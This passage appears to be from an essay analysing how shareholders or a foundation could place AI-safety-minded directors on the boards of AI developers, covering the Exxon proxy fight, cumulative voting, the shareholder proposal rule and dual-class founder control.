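The court held that the SEC had failed to assess the rule's economic effects properly, not that federal proxy access was unlawful in itself. Ginsburg, who wrote the opinion, found that the SEC had assumed frequent use of the rule when estimating its benefits and infrequent use when estimating its costs. The SEC had forecast that 51 companies a year would receive nominations. It had also relied on two weak studies for its claim that dissident directors improve company performance, and had dismissed others that pointed the other way. One of the dismissed studies found that companies where dissidents won seats did 19% to 40% worse than their peers over the next two years. The dissidents may not have caused this, since shareholders are more likely to revolt at companies that are already in trouble.

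The court also said that the SEC had avoided the question of how union and government pension funds might use the rule. Such investors might care more about jobs than about the share price, and could impose costs on a company even when their candidate had little chance of winning. Much the same could be said about a foundation that wants slower AI development. The foundation could reply that shareholders are free to vote its candidate down, and that a company's other shareholders also lose money if it causes a disaster. The foundation would be wise to prepare for the accusation, because the company is bound to make it.

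A companion change survived, and it stopped companies from keeping shareholder proposals to establish proxy access off their ballots. Shareholders then pressed for proxy access one company at a time, and Microsoft adopted a bylaw granting it in August 2015.

### Engine No. 1 at ExxonMobil

The best evidence that a tiny shareholder can win is the campaign at ExxonMobil by Engine No. 1, a new hedge fund that owned about 0.02% of the company. In December 2020 the fund announced that it would run four candidates for the board. Sharfman (2021), in *The Illusion of Success*, values its stake at less than $40 million, while Hart Energy values it at $50 million in a company worth nearly $250 billion. Exxon's share price rose during the campaign, which probably explains the difference.

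Engine No. 1 made a financial argument about climate change. It said Exxon was badly prepared for a world that would burn less oil, and that the board's mistakes were already costing shareholders money. *The Campaign to Reenergize ExxonMobil* (2021), a case study from New York University, compares Exxon's returns over the previous ten years with those of Chevron, Shell, Total and BP. MSCI's *Exxon Mobil* (2021) notes that the directors lacked executive experience in oil and gas, and that in 2020 the company issued more debt than it paid out in dividends and share buybacks.

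Many large investors were unhappy with Exxon before Engine No. 1 began its campaign. BlackRock and Vanguard, which manage index funds and other investments for millions of savers, had supported a 2017 resolution asking Exxon to assess and disclose its climate risks. In 2020 BlackRock and CalSTRS, the pension fund for California's teachers, voted against some of the board's candidates.

Exxon fought Engine No. 1's campaign by spending tens of millions of dollars on publicity, publishing more about its emissions and coming out in support of cutting carbon. It also settled with a larger hedge fund, D.E. Shaw, and added new directors in March 2021. Shareholder Forum's *How Exxon Lost a Board Battle With a Small Hedge* (2021), a repost of a New York Times article, says Exxon used this agreement to press Engine No. 1 to give up. Engine No. 1 briefly worried that it would lose support, but by April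 the big public pension funds of California and New York State had backed its campaign.

The proxy adviser ISS then recommended three of the four challengers, and Glass Lewis, another adviser, recommended two. The index fund managers' votes were decisive. Morningstar's *Exxon Battle Was About More Than Board Seats* (2021) gives BlackRock's stake as 6.7%, and the combined stake of Vanguard and State Street as 13.9%. BlackRock voted for three of the challengers and Vanguard for two, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Was the Exxon Fight a Bellwether?* (2021). Skadden's *What the Exxon Mobil Shareholder Votes Mean* (2021) reports that State Street supported at least two. The British investor Legal & General had also backed the campaign, Fortune (2021) reported.

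Engine No. 1 won three of the twelve seats. Its successful candidates were Gregory Goff, who had run an oil refiner; Kaisa Hietala, who had built up a renewable fuels business; and Alexander Karsner, a former US energy official. They won even though individual investors, who usually side with management, owned about 40% of the shares. Exxon's chief executive, Darren Woods, said he looked forward to working with the new directors.

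Reuters reported in June 2021, citing unnamed sources, that Engine No. 1 had spent only $12.5 million. Even that was a strange investment for a holder of 0.02%, because Exxon would have had to gain $62.5 billion, about a quarter of its market value, for the stake to repay the campaign. Engine No. 1 also gained a reputation that could attract clients. A foundation needs no financial return, so it is better suited to this kind of campaign than most investors, provided it can find the money.

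It is less clear what the three directors achieved. Sharfman calls the victory an illusion because Engine No. 1 never gave Exxon a roadmap for improvement. He wrote within a year of the vote, which is early to judge a board in an industry that plans decades ahead. In January 2022 Exxon set a target of net zero emissions from its own operations by 2050, which excludes emissions from the fuel its customers burn. In 2023 it agreed to buy Pioneer Natural Resources, a large shale oil producer, for about $60 billion. Exxon was under pressure from many sides and might have set the target without the new directors. The purchase suggests that they either could not turn the company away from oil or did not want to.

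### Would the argument work for AI safety?

Engine No. 1 could point to ten years of poor returns, but a challenger at Amazon can't make a similar argument, since Boardroom Alpha reports that Amazon's shares returned 25.8% in the year before the 2026 meeting. Investors who are making a lot of money will probably be reluctant to replace a director over a danger that hasn't yet cost them money.

The argument about expertise applies better to AI developers. BlackRock supported Goff, Hietala and Karsner partly because they knew the energy business and Exxon's directors didn't. A safety campaign could ask whether each current director can judge the quality of a test for dangerous capabilities. If none can, a large investor can vote for the campaign's researcher without believing that AI threatens humanity. This would work best with a candidate who has run an organization as well as published papers,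 because investors will also want a director who can read a balance sheet.

Index funds in particular also have a financial reason to support a safety-minded director, because they own shares in almost every listed company. In the earlier example, a release with a 1% chance of catastrophe gained the developer's shareholders $1.5 billion on average and cost everyone else $10 billion. If an index manager's clients owned 5% of every listed company, they would gain $75 million on average from their shares in the developer. But if half the outside damage fell on other listed companies, they would lose 5% of $5 billion, or $250 million, on average from their shares in those companies, so they would be better off if the board held the model back.

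The 1% estimate is the weak point because nobody has data on AI catastrophes comparable to the oil demand forecasts and carbon prices that Exxon's investors could study. A manager who thinks the chance is one in 10,000 will reach the opposite conclusion. The manager also votes on behalf of clients who may disagree about these questions. The new director would owe duties to Amazon and to its shareholders only as Amazon shareholders, so she might not be free to weigh the damage to their other investments.

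A foundation would therefore do better to begin with risks that investors already recognise, such as lawsuits, regulation and the loss of customers after a serious incident. It might also get a safety-minded director appointed without a vote. Exxon added directors under an agreement with D.E. Shaw during its proxy fight with Engine No. 1. A technology company might likewise prefer to appoint a respected safety researcher than to go through a proxy fight over whether its products are dangerous.

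### Cumulative voting

A challenger would need far less support under cumulative voting, which lets shareholders give all their votes to one candidate. A short calculation gives the stake required for any number of seats.

Suppose shareholders vote S shares in an election for N seats, and a holder with x shares wants to win k of the seats. With one vote per share for each seat, the holder has Nx votes and gives Nx/k to each of k candidates. To keep one of them out, the other shareholders need N − k + 1 candidates with at least as many votes each. They have N(S − x) votes to share among those candidates, which comes to N(S − x)/(N − k + 1) apiece. The holder is sure of all k seats if Nx/k is the larger number, which simplifies to:

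x > kS/(N + 1)

Under cumulative voting, a holder needs just over 12.5% of the shares voted to win one of seven seats. One of Nvidia's ten seats would take just over 9.1%, and one of Amazon's 11 just over 8.3%. If every Amazon share voted, that stake would cost about $233 billion, so cumulative voting would not let a foundation buy enough shares to win a seat. But it would let a group of sympathetic pension funds elect a safety director with just over a twelfth of the votes, when an ordinary contest for one seat may take more than half. At Exxon, BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street could have filled two of the twelve seats on their own with their combined 20.6%.

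Cumulative voting would also make the director harder to remove. At a Delaware company that uses it, shareholders cannot remove one director without cause if the votes against removal would have been enough to elect that director.

In Delaware, shareholders have cumulative voting only if the charter grants it. Washington and California give shareholders the right by default, but Washington lets companies opt out in their founding documents, and California lets listed companies do so. Microsoft has opted out. At Amazon and Nvidia, the board would have to propose a charter amendment before shareholders could vote on it, and few directors will propose a change that makes their own seats easier to lose. Shareholders could ask for the change in a non-binding proposal, but the biggest investors have little reason to support one, as they already have enough votes to decide most contests.

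Companies also object that a director elected by a small group may feel obliged to serve that group. This worry is reasonable when the director is backed by, say, a supplier that wants better contracts. It is less persuasive against a safety director, who would have one of the board's 11 votes and the same legal duties as the other directors.

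## Shareholder proposals and votes against sitting directors

Nominating a director at Amazon through proxy access requires holding about $84 billion of shares. A shareholder with $25,000 of shares can instead submit a proposal for a shareholder vote, asking the board to recruit a safety-minded director. The threshold is so much lower because the board can usually ignore the result. Small shareholders can also vote against sitting directors, which may remove one but doesn't let shareholders choose the successor.

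### Getting a proposal onto the ballot

Since 1942 a federal rule, now called Rule 14a-8, has required listed companies to print certain shareholder proposals in their proxy materials. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Shareholder Proposal Rule* (2026), the SEC reasoned that a company misleads shareholders if it asks for their votes without mentioning a proposal it knows someone will make.

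Under the SEC's *Shareholder proposals*, the text of the rule, a shareholder qualifies by holding voting shares worth at least:

- $2,000 for three years,
- $15,000 for two years, or
- $25,000 for one year.

Before the SEC tightened the rule in 2020, a shareholder could file a proposal after holding $2,000 of stock for one year. Shareholders can't pool their holdings to reach a threshold, and each may submit only one proposal per meeting. All shareholders must hold their stock for at least a year before filing, so someone who bought Anthropic shares on the day the company listed can't file a proposal before November 19, 2027, however many they bought.

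The proposal and its supporting argument may not exceed 500 words in total, but the rule does not limit the length of the company's reply. The proponent must offer to meet the company within a month of filing, keep the shares until the annual meeting, and present the proposal there or send a representative. If nobody attends to present it, without a good reason, the company can exclude that shareholder's proposals for the next two calendar years.

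A company may also exclude a proposal on any of 13 grounds. Some, such as personal grievances and demands for a specific dividend, have little to do with AI safety. Four of the others could easily catch a safety campaign:

- Director elections. A proposal may not put forward a particular person for the board or question a director's competence. A foundation can ask Amazon to recruit someone who understands AI risk, but it can't name Paul Christiano or write that the current directors don't understand the models.
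- Ordinary business. Companies can exclude proposals about their day-to-day operations, and a request to delay a particular model might well count as one.
- Substantial implementation. A company whose audit committee already reviews AI could argue that it has done what the proposal asks.
- State law. A proposal that orders the board to do something is usually improper under the law of the state where the company is incorporated.

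Companies can keep a shareholder proposal from reaching a vote even when it concerns something of great public importance. The ordinary business exclusion dates from 1954, but companies could leave out proposals on awkward subjects even before that. In 1951, SEC staff let the bus company Greyhound omit a proposal that it consider ending racially segregated seating. During the Vietnam War, the staff also sided with Dow Chemical when shareholders asked it to stop making napalm.

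A company can exclude a proposal if the latest vote on the same subject took place within the past three years and fell short of a minimum level of support. That minimum is 5% if shareholders have voted on the subject once in the past five years, 15% if they have voted twice, and 25% if they have voted three or more times.

### Requests and binding bylaws

Nearly all shareholder proposals are precatory, meaning they are requests that don't bind the board. If 90% of Amazon's shareholders voted for a proposal to recruit a safety director, the board could still lawfully decline. Proponents accept this because Delaware law leaves management of the company to the board.

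The main exception is a proposal to amend the bylaws, which shareholders can change without the board's consent. The leading case on what such a bylaw may contain is the Delaware Supreme Court's *CA, Inc. v. AFSCME Employees Pension Plan* (2008). AFSCME, a union pension fund, proposed a bylaw requiring the software company CA to repay shareholders' reasonable expenses when they ran candidates for fewer than half the board seats and won at least one. Repayment was capped at the amount CA itself had spent on the election. A bylaw like this would greatly help a safety foundation, which could count on repayment if its candidate won.

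CA tried to exclude the proposal. The two sides sent the SEC conflicting opinions from their own Delaware lawyers, so the SEC asked the court. The judges first decided that the bylaw was a proper subject for a shareholder vote because it concerned the process of electing directors. They explained that bylaws may set the procedure by which a board decides but may not dictate its business decisions.

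However, the Delaware Supreme Court held that this bylaw would break the law because in some cases it would prevent directors from fully exercising their fiduciary duties. For example, it could have forced CA to pay for a campaign that a competitor had run to damage the company. In 2009, Delaware's legislature changed the statute to allow bylaws that reimburse election expenses, but the court's limit still applies to bylaws on other subjects.

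Shareholders could therefore probably require a board to read an independent safety report before voting on a major release, but they couldn't forbid the release. The requirement would have to let directors go ahead without the report when their duties demanded it.

A bylaw on how the board votes might achieve more. The judges cited an earlier case in which they had upheld a shareholders' bylaw that required every director to be present and to approve before the board could act. A similar rule for risky releases would give a lone safety director a veto. A court could refuse to enforce the bylaw if it operated unfairly, and any board would fight it much harder than a request for a report. At a founder-controlled company, it would pass only if the founder supported it.

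### The SEC's retreat from the rule

For decades, a company that wanted to exclude a shareholder proposal asked SEC staff for a no-action letter, in which the staff said they wouldn't recommend enforcement if the company left the proposal out. The letters weren't binding, but companies and shareholders generally treated them as final.

In October 2025 the SEC's chairman, Paul Atkins, questioned whether Delaware law allowed precatory (non-binding) proposals. He expressed "high confidence" that staff would let companies exclude them if a lawyer's opinion supported the view that it did not. In November the staff stopped judging the other grounds for exclusion. A company only had to state that it had a reasonable basis for excluding a proposal, and the staff would reply that they didn't object. No company asked to use the state-law argument that season, according to the SEC's *Updated Statement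 Regarding the Division of Corporation Finance’s Role* (2026). In August 2026 the staff stopped replying altogether, though companies must still notify the SEC of their reasons.

The change had less effect on the 2026 season than its critics might have expected. A&O Shearman's *Filling The Void* (2026) counts 627 proposals, down 19% from 2025, of which 398 went to a vote. Social proposals fell from 209 to 141 and environmental ones from 110 to 75, while governance proposals rose by about 21%. A foundation should therefore probably present its request as a matter of board expertise, which is a governance question, instead of asking the company to protect society from AI.

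Shareholders who think a company has wrongly excluded their proposal now have to sue. They brought six such cases in the 2026 season, after about fifty years with hardly any. New York pension funds sued AT&T for leaving out a request for workforce diversity data, and AT&T soon agreed to include it. Three of the six cases settled, the companies largely won two, and the proponent won one. A holder with $2,000 of shares can use the shareholder proposal rule cheaply only if the company doesn't try to exclude the proposal.

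On September 16, 2026, the SEC proposed to abolish Rule 14a-8. The SEC's *Rescission of Rule 14a-8 and Amendments to Rule 14a-4(c)* (2026) argues that the agency never had the authority to make the rule, and that states and companies should decide which proposals to allow. The public could comment until November 20. Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner's *SEC Proposes To Rescind Rule 14a-8 And Streamline Proxy Solicitation Procedural Requirements* (2026) considers adoption likely, because Republican presidents appointed all the current commissioners, but expects lawsuits. Corso's *SEC Told Axing Proposal Rule Could Spur Shareholder Suits* (2026) reports that some commenters warned that abolishing the rule would bring more shareholder suits against companies. A&O Shearman thinks the rule will probably still apply in the 2027 season.

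Without the rule, a small holder would have to follow the company's advance notice bylaw and pay to send out proxy materials. A companion change would make doing this less useful. At present, if a proponent solicits enough shareholders to pass a proposal and meets some notice requirements, the company can't use its general authority over other shareholders' proxies to vote against it. Under the amended rule, the company could vote a shareholder's proxy against the proposal unless that shareholder ticked a box to refuse, according to the National Law Review's *SEC Proposes to Rescind Shareholder Proposal Rule and Modernize Proxy Solicitation* (2026).

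Most people don't tick boxes like this. If the holders of 60% of a company's shares return its card, and the holders of a tenth of those shares tick the box, the company could vote the other nine-tenths, or 54% of all its shares, against the proposal. The proposal would then fail even if every other shareholder supported it.

### The Texas threshold

Texas shows what state law might look like without the federal rule. The Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 1057*, in force since September 2025, lets listed companies opt in to stricter conditions if they have their main office in the state or list on an approved exchange there. Proponents must then:

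1. hold voting shares worth $1 million, or 3% of the voting shares;
2. have held them for six months before the meeting, and keep them until it ends; and
3. solicit the holders of at least 67% of the votes.

At a company worth a trillion dollars, a 3% stake would be worth $30 billion, so everyone would use the $1 million option. That is still 40 times the highest federal threshold, although Texas lets shareholders pool their holdings. The duty to solicit holders of 67% of the voting power may be the bigger obstacle, since it matches the requirement for a contested election even though the board may be free to ignore the proposal. The statute exempts director nominations, so nominating a candidate might be almost as easy for a foundation as proposing that the board find one.

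SpaceX, which develops the Grok models, moved its incorporation from Delaware to Texas in 2024. According to a letter quoted in Fortune (2026), Texas's new code adds "procedural hurdles" to shareholder proposals and proxy contests. Officials from New York and California share this concern. Sen, Kerber and McGee also report that SpaceX's shareholders will find it harder to get proposals to a vote.

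Unless the SEC abolishes Rule 14a-8, a shareholder could argue that the rule overrides the Texas conditions. In 1947 a federal appeals court held that the financial company Transamerica couldn't use its bylaws to exclude proposals that the SEC's rule required it to include. A state statute might withstand this argument better than a bylaw.

### How shareholders have voted on AI

The first shareholder proposal on AI, in 2019, concerned the human rights risks of Amazon's facial recognition software. The consultancy FTI counted seven AI proposals in 2023 and 16 in 2024, according to Board Agenda, and none of the 2024 proposals won a majority. The most successful received 43.3% of the vote at Netflix and 37.5% at Apple. Index funds linked to the AFL-CIO, the American trade union federation, had filed the same proposal at both companies, asking for a report on how the company used AI, how the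 board oversaw that use, and any ethical guidelines the company had adopted. Netflix's board called the proposal "too vague" and said it could lead the company to publish "competitively harmful information".

These figures are high for proposals that the boards opposed, but they are weak evidence of support for safety-minded directors. A report costs a company little, and an investor may want one just to learn whether AI will affect profits. A request for a particular kind of director interferes more with the board's choices, so it would probably receive fewer votes. Thompson and colleagues describe overall support for AI proposals as modest, and list the subjects as ethics, bias, privacy, jobs and sources of data. An investor could support all of these proposals without a view on whether a model might escape human control.

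At founder-controlled companies, the published percentage also hides what the other shareholders think. Suppose a founder casts 60% of the votes, which is close to Mark Zuckerberg's share at Meta, and votes against a proposal for a safety director. If the proposal gets 10% of all votes, its support among everyone else is 10 ÷ (100 − 60), or 25%. (The true figure is higher if executives and other allies of the founder also vote against.)

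The same arithmetic makes the federal resubmission thresholds much harsher at such companies:

| Earlier votes on the subject | Total support needed to return | Support needed from other shareholders if the founder casts 60% against |
|---|---|---|
| One | 5% | 12.5% |
| Two | 15% | 37.5% |
| Three or more | 25% | 62.5% |

After three votes, the company could therefore keep a proposal off the ballot for the next three years even if half of the outside shareholders had supported it. The same level of support would be a serious embarrassment at Microsoft.

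### Voting against directors

A shareholder whose proposals fail can urge others to vote against a director. The obvious target is the chair of the committee responsible for AI. *Shareholder Engagement in Flux* (Nowell, Barros and Reed, 2026) reports that these campaigns are increasing. Such campaigns are much cheaper than running a candidate because the campaigner needs no nominee or proxy card.

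Under plurality voting, a campaign against an unopposed director can embarrass the director but not unseat them. Many companies with majority voting require a director who loses to offer to resign, and the other directors usually decide whether to accept. If they do, they could pick a replacement who knows even less about AI. Shareholders who want faster releases can use the same vote against a safety-minded director.

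The large investors whose votes would decide such a campaign have started to take an interest in AI. Board Agenda reports that Norges, which manages Norway's sovereign wealth fund, and the British asset manager LGIM have published what they expect of companies on AI governance. But the proxy adviser Glass Lewis said in its 2025 guidelines that it would generally not oppose directors over AI oversight unless poor oversight had already caused shareholders material harm. Waiting for harm makes sense with a biased hiring tool, because the company can fix the tool and investors can replace the director, but it is a poor policy for catastrophic risks, where the harm may be irreversible.

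Individual investors may become harder to win over. SEC staff have approved programmes in which these investors give a standing instruction to vote their shares as management recommends, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *In A Historic Change, SEC Proposes To Rescind Rule 14a-8* (2026). A campaigner would have to persuade investors who had given this instruction to cancel or override it before their votes could count against a director.

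### Do these votes work by starting negotiations?

Supporters of these tools argue that majority votes are a poor measure of their effect, because a company facing an awkward vote will often make a deal beforehand. According to Mondaq's *SEC Proposes Rescission Of Rule 14a-8* (2026), the SEC cites persistently high withdrawal rates as a sign that proponents do use proposals to extract compromises. The SEC considers this a misuse of the rule, but a foundation that wanted a safety director would welcome a compromise.

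There is some evidence that shareholder proposals on AI can influence companies even when they win only modest support. Thompson et al. write that several such proposals prompted companies to commit to stronger oversight and reporting. In corporate governance more broadly, Microsoft's proxy access bylaw and the shareholder revolt at Exxon both came after shareholders had applied milder pressure.

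None of this shows that a proposal would produce a safety director. When shareholders withdraw a proposal, outsiders learn that the two sides reached an agreement, but not whether the company gave up anything it wanted to keep. Companies have good reason to offer what they had already planned, and adding a paragraph about AI to the annual report is a much easier concession than giving up one of 11 board seats. At Exxon, directors lost their seats only after an investor paid for a campaign to elect rival candidates.

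Critics also object that so few people use the rule. Atkins complained that one individual was behind about 41% of the proposals that went to a vote in the 2025–26 season, and that only 8% of that person's proposals won majorities, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *SEC Chairman Signals Reassessment of Rule 14a-8 Regime*. He called this the "tyranny of the minority", which overstates the minority's power, since it lost most of its votes and most of them were non-binding. The better criticism is that companies have to spend time and money answering proposals that most shareholders don't want.

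The negotiation argument is most convincing at a company without a controlling founder, when several large funds have said privately that they are unhappy with the board. In that case, the foundation should ask for something it can check. It could offer to withdraw its proposal if the board added experience in testing advanced AI to its published criteria for new directors and agreed to interview at least two candidates who met those criteria before filling the next vacancy.

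## Founder control through shares with extra votes

Bargaining over a shareholder proposal works best when the board is afraid of losing the vote. The boards of Meta, Alphabet and SpaceX don't have that fear, because the founders cast more than half the votes. All three companies develop large AI models (SpaceX now contains xAI, the maker of Grok). They also have a dual-class structure, in which the founders' shares carry ten votes each and the shares that the public can buy carry one or, for Alphabet's Class C, none.

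### How a small stake becomes a majority

Suppose the founders own a fraction e of a company in shares with m votes each, and everyone else's shares carry one vote. If the company has 1,000 shares, the founders have 1,000 × me votes and the others have 1,000 × (1 − e). The founders' portion of all the votes is therefore:

me / (me + 1 − e)

Suppose founders own a fraction e of the company and their shares carry m votes each, while all other shares carry one. The founders have half the votes when me = 1 − e, which gives e = 1/(m + 1). With ten votes per share, they need one eleventh of the company, or about 9.1%. If they own 13% of a company with 1,000 shares, they have 1,300 votes against 870, or about 60%. With 100 votes per share, they need just under 1% of the company for half the votes.

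Non-voting shares lower the threshold further. If they make up a fraction n of the company, the founders reach half the votes with (1 − n)/(m + 1) of the equity. Alphabet's annual report for 2025 lists 5,438 million Class C shares, about 45% of the total, so its founders need only about 5% of the equity.

| Company | Founders' votes | Founders' equity | Votes left for everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
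| Meta | 60.8% | 13.5% | 39.2% |
| Alphabet | 52.7% | At least 6.2% | 47.3% |
| SpaceX | 82.3% | Uncertain, perhaps 40% to 50% | 17.7% |

The voting figure for Mark Zuckerberg comes from Meta's *Definitive Proxy Statement* (2026), and his equity figure is calculated from its share counts. Alphabet's *Notice of 2026 Annual Meeting of Shareholders and Proxy Statement* (2026) reports that Larry Page holds 27.4% of the votes and Sergey Brin 25.3%. Their equity figures are minimums because the document leaves out any Class C shares they own.

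Elon Musk's voting power at SpaceX was 85.1% before the company listed in June 2026, according to investingLive (2026). SpaceX's *S-1/A*, a draft of its prospectus, projected 82.3% after the offering if the underwriters bought all the extra shares available to them, which they did. The Next Web's *SpaceX’s public IPO filing confirms Musk and insiders retain dominant voting control* (2026) puts his share of the equity at about 42%, but investingLive's figures for each class of shares imply roughly half.

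In an ordinary election, a founder with a majority of the votes can fill every board seat. At Meta, a safety candidate backed by every shareholder except Mark Zuckerberg would get 39.2% of the votes and lose. BlackRock owns about 6% of Meta and has 2.8% of the votes, while Zuckerberg owns roughly twice as much and has more than twenty times as many votes. The three big fund managers that decided the ExxonMobil contest with a fifth of the shares could not have changed the result at Meta.

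Zuckerberg's fellow directors are as secure in their seats as he is. In the 2026 election, John Elkann received the least support of Meta's twelve candidates, with 82.7%, according to corpgov's *Meta AGM Results*. If Zuckerberg voted for him, at least 44% of the other votes cast went against Elkann, who would have kept his seat even if all of them had.

Cumulative voting would let Meta's outside shareholders, who hold 39.2% of the votes, fill five of twelve board seats, and Alphabet's, who hold 47.3%, fill five of ten. SpaceX's outside shareholders still could not fill any, because Musk has a second safeguard that the other founders lack.

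### One founder, two founders and a double lock

Fortune (2026) reports that Musk's Class B shares elect a majority of SpaceX's board regardless of how everyone else votes. RTÉ describes a board of nine, so Class B should fill at least five seats. All the shares vote together on the other four, and Musk has 82.3% of those votes. The other shareholders have 17.7%, which is too little to elect a director even with cumulative voting, because a candidate for one of the four seats would need more than a fifth of the votes.

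Musk would therefore still choose most of SpaceX's board even if the company issued so many ordinary shares that he fell below half the combined votes, as long as he held most of the Class B votes. Zuckerberg has no such guarantee, but Meta would have to issue about 1.2 billion new Class A shares, increasing its total share count by almost half, before Class B shares lost their majority of the votes.

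Alphabet is the most promising of the three for a campaigner because Page and Brin have a majority only when they vote together. If Page supported a safety candidate and Brin opposed her, she would start with 27.4% of the votes and need another 22.6 points from the remaining 47.3, or about 48% of them. With Brin's support instead of Page's, she would need about 52%. She could not win if both founders opposed her, but the vote would be close if she persuaded one of them. Nothing suggests that they disagree about safety, though, and a foundation that tried to divide them might unite them against its candidate.

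### Extra votes in the boardroom

Shares with extra votes let a founder choose who sits on the board, but they don't count when the board votes. Eleven of Meta's twelve directors are independent under Nasdaq's rules. If all eleven voted to hold back a model, Zuckerberg would be outvoted. He could then use his shares to replace them, but he would have to do it in public and explain why eleven people he had previously supported were all wrong.

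Weighted votes for directors remove even this obstacle. Palazzolo and Mascarenhas, in *Thinking Machines Lab CEO Has Unusual Control in Andreessen-Led Deal*, reported that Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, was negotiating such an arrangement at her new company, which was raising $2 billion at a valuation of $10 billion. She would have as many votes as all the other directors combined, plus one. On a board of five, she would have five votes and the others four between them. Adding directors wouldn't let the others outvote her, because her votes would increase with the size of the board.

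Palazzolo wrote in *VCs Are Giving AI Founders Ever More Leverage* that this amounted to a full veto over decisions such as accepting a takeover or firing executives. It would go further than a veto, since Murati could also approve things that everyone else opposed. The founding team was also to have shares with 100 times the usual votes. Thinking Machines declined to comment to Fortune (2025), so the evidence for these terms is reporting on the deal rather than a published charter.

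An investor quoted by Fortune objected that the arrangement "invalidates the core function of the board". This is right about the board's decisions. If an investor negotiated a seat for a safety director on such a board, she could read the board's papers and argue her case, but her vote could never change the result, even if every other director except the founder agreed with her.

### What a controlled company may skip

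Nasdaq and the New York Stock Exchange require most of a listed company's board to be independent, and require independent directors to oversee executive pay and the choice of board candidates. A controlled company, in which one holder or group has more than half the votes for directors, is exempt from these rules.

A controlled company still needs an audit committee made up entirely of independent directors, and its independent directors must meet regularly without the managers. It must also tell shareholders that it is using the exemptions. If the founder later loses control, the exchanges give the company about a year to meet the full requirements.

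SpaceX said in its prospectus that it intended to use the exemptions. Meta qualifies for them but has chosen to keep a mostly independent board, and an independent committee must approve anyone the board nominates. At Alphabet, seven of the ten directors are independent, and so are all members of its main committees. Whether Alphabet counts as a controlled company depends on whether Page and Brin are formally acting as a group, but this matters little while it meets the usual standards.

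The exemptions make less difference to safety than they might seem to. No exchange requires a company to have a director who understands AI, and people with business ties to a company can still qualify as independent directors. Meta's board classed Dana White and Patrick Collison as independent after considering that White's Ultimate Fighting Championship had a sponsorship agreement with Meta and that Collison's company, Stripe, processed payments for it. White sits on Meta's risk and strategy committee with two technology investors and the philanthropist John Arnold. The committee started in June 2025 and met twice that year. The audit and privacy committee is also partly responsible for generative AI, and its members must also meet the terms of a federal privacy order.

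Founders can appoint better-qualified people. Alphabet's board includes Frances Arnold, a professor of chemical engineering, bioengineering and biochemistry at the California Institute of Technology. She should be able to judge how well a test measures a model's ability to help make a pathogen. But Page and Brin can remove her with or without cause.

### Getting the founder's consent

The easiest way to seat a safety-minded director at these companies is to persuade the founder. At Meta, any shareholder can write to the nominating committee and suggest a candidate, and the committee says it applies the same criteria whoever makes the suggestion. If the committee recommends the candidate, Zuckerberg only has to be willing to vote for her, or at least not to vote against her.

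Some founders might agree. Musk has warned about the dangers of AI for more than a decade. But a founder who worries about AI may still believe he is the best person to handle the danger. He may want a safety director's advice without wanting her to outvote him.

A director's seat is also very insecure if she holds it only because the founder approves of her. If she knows that one person can remove her, she may avoid the confrontation she was appointed for. To reassure her, the founder could create a special share that elects one director and give it to a trust, as Anthropic did.

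Founder control makes it unusually easy to refuse a safety director, but also to give one a secure seat by amending the company's charter. At Microsoft, the board would have to propose the amendment and then persuade the holders of more than half the shares. At Meta, the board would still have to propose it, but Zuckerberg's votes should be enough to pass it. Texas, where SpaceX is incorporated, normally requires a two-thirds majority for such amendments, and Musk holds more than two-thirds of the votes.

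### Reserving some seats for public shareholders

A founder who doesn't want a trust choosing directors could let ordinary shareholders choose a few. The New York Times Company has done this for decades. Holders of its publicly traded Class A shares elect 30% of the board, and holders of its Class B shares elect the rest. The Ochs-Sulzberger family keeps control because a trust for the family owns most of the Class B shares.

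The public seats there give outside shareholders some influence. In 2008 two investment firms, Harbinger Capital Partners and Firebrand Partners, nominated their own candidates after building up nearly a fifth of the Class A shares, and the company agreed to add two of them to the board. The firms wanted business changes unrelated to safety, but safety-minded pension funds could use the same right to nominate directors.

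Under the Times's rule, Meta's public shareholders would elect four of the twelve directors, rounding up. Zuckerberg controls about 0.03% of the Class A shares, so he would have almost no influence over those four seats. A safety candidate would still need to persuade the big fund managers and win a contested election, as she would at Amazon. But she could win, and Zuckerberg couldn't remove her without cause, because only the class that elected her could do that.

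The change would be even simpler at SpaceX, where Class B already elects a majority of the board separately. The company would only have to let Class A alone elect the remaining directors. Musk held 12.3% of Class A before the listing, so he would have some influence over those seats but would be far from controlling them. His own directors would still be a majority and could win any board vote on which they agreed.

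Founders can reasonably object that public shareholders might fill their seats with directors who want faster releases and higher profits. The seats give outsiders a say, but whether they use it to push for caution depends on what the fund managers think.

### Sunsets

A sunset is a clause that ends the founders' extra votes, either on a fixed date or after an event such as a founder's death, retirement or sale of most of their shares. Anthropic's Class F, for example, ends when too few of the founders remain.

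Shareholders have asked for a time limit on the extra votes at both Meta and Alphabet. PRI's *Give Each Share an Equal Vote at Meta (FACEBOOK, INC.)* quotes a proposal that the board phase them out within seven years or another period it can justify. PRI's *Give Each Share an Equal Vote at Google Inc. (Alphabet Inc.)* has nearly the same wording. A proposal on Meta's dual-class structure won 26.5% of the vote in 2026. If Zuckerberg opposed it, at least two-thirds of the other votes were in favour. But the founders would have to agree to give up their extra votes.

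The time to demand a sunset is before a company lists. Google went public in 2004 and Facebook in 2012, so a seven-year limit would have ended their founders' extra votes in 2011 and 2019, before either company had released a chatbot like ChatGPT. But a company that listed in 2026 with the same limit would keep its founder in control until 2033, and by then it may be too late to affect the most dangerous models.

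Meta's Class B shares could fall below half the votes if, for instance, Zuckerberg converted about a third of his into ordinary shares to sell them. Under Meta's charter, the company would then switch to a staggered board, and only the directors could fill vacancies. Outside shareholders would therefore need at least two annual meetings to elect a majority of the board.

A staggered board would slow a safety campaign, but it would also protect any safety director already on it. Shareholders could no longer remove her without cause, and she might not face another election for three years. The sitting directors would decide who got the longest first term. A foundation that had persuaded Zuckerberg to accept a safety director should therefore try to get her onto the board before his control ended.

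Ending founder control lets the other shareholders choose the directors. A safety-minded candidate still has to win their votes, which costs as much as it does at any other listed company.

### Conditions before a listing

While the company still needs their money, investors can ask for a reserved board seat or a sunset clause that ends the founder's extra votes. They should insist that the term be written into the charter, so that it still applies after the company goes public.

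Investors have increasingly been conceding extra votes to founders. Lichtenberg reports that 41% of all US companies that went public in 2025 had more than one class of shares, compared with about 10% over the previous 45 years. Among technology companies, 15 out of 31 did. At Thinking Machines, investors were preparing to accept weighted votes for a director as well.

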